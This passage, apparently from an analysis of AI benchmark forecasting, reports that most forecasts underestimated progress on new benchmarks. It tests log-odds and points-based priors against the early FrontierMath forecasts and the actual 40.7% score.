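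Eight of the eleven forecasts were too low. Most of the bias was in forecasts for new benchmarks, where scores ended on average 0.9 higher in log-odds than forecast, compared with 0.15 for older benchmarks. Different people made the forecasts and several of the eleven share a benchmark, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Most of the error for new benchmarks comes from MATH in 2022 and FrontierMath before o3.

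The early FrontierMath forecasts are the best available test of a prior based on first-year gains. In early December 2024, FrontierMath was a few weeks old and its best score was 2%. By then, seven of the thirteen benchmarks in the record had completed a first year (LAMBADA, SQuAD, SWAG, MMLU, MATH, SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond), with an average log-odds gain of 1.60. A t-distribution fitted to those seven gains gives a median forecast of 9% for FrontierMath a year later, which is no better than the survey's median. The 95th percentile is 48%, or 59% if the past gains have a correlation of 0.2. The actual score was 40.7%, which is inside the 90% interval in both cases.

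Measuring the gains in points would have given a much better central forecast of 29%, since the median gain of the seven was 27.1 points. But this is only one case, and gains in points still give forecasts above 100% for benchmarks with high launch scores.
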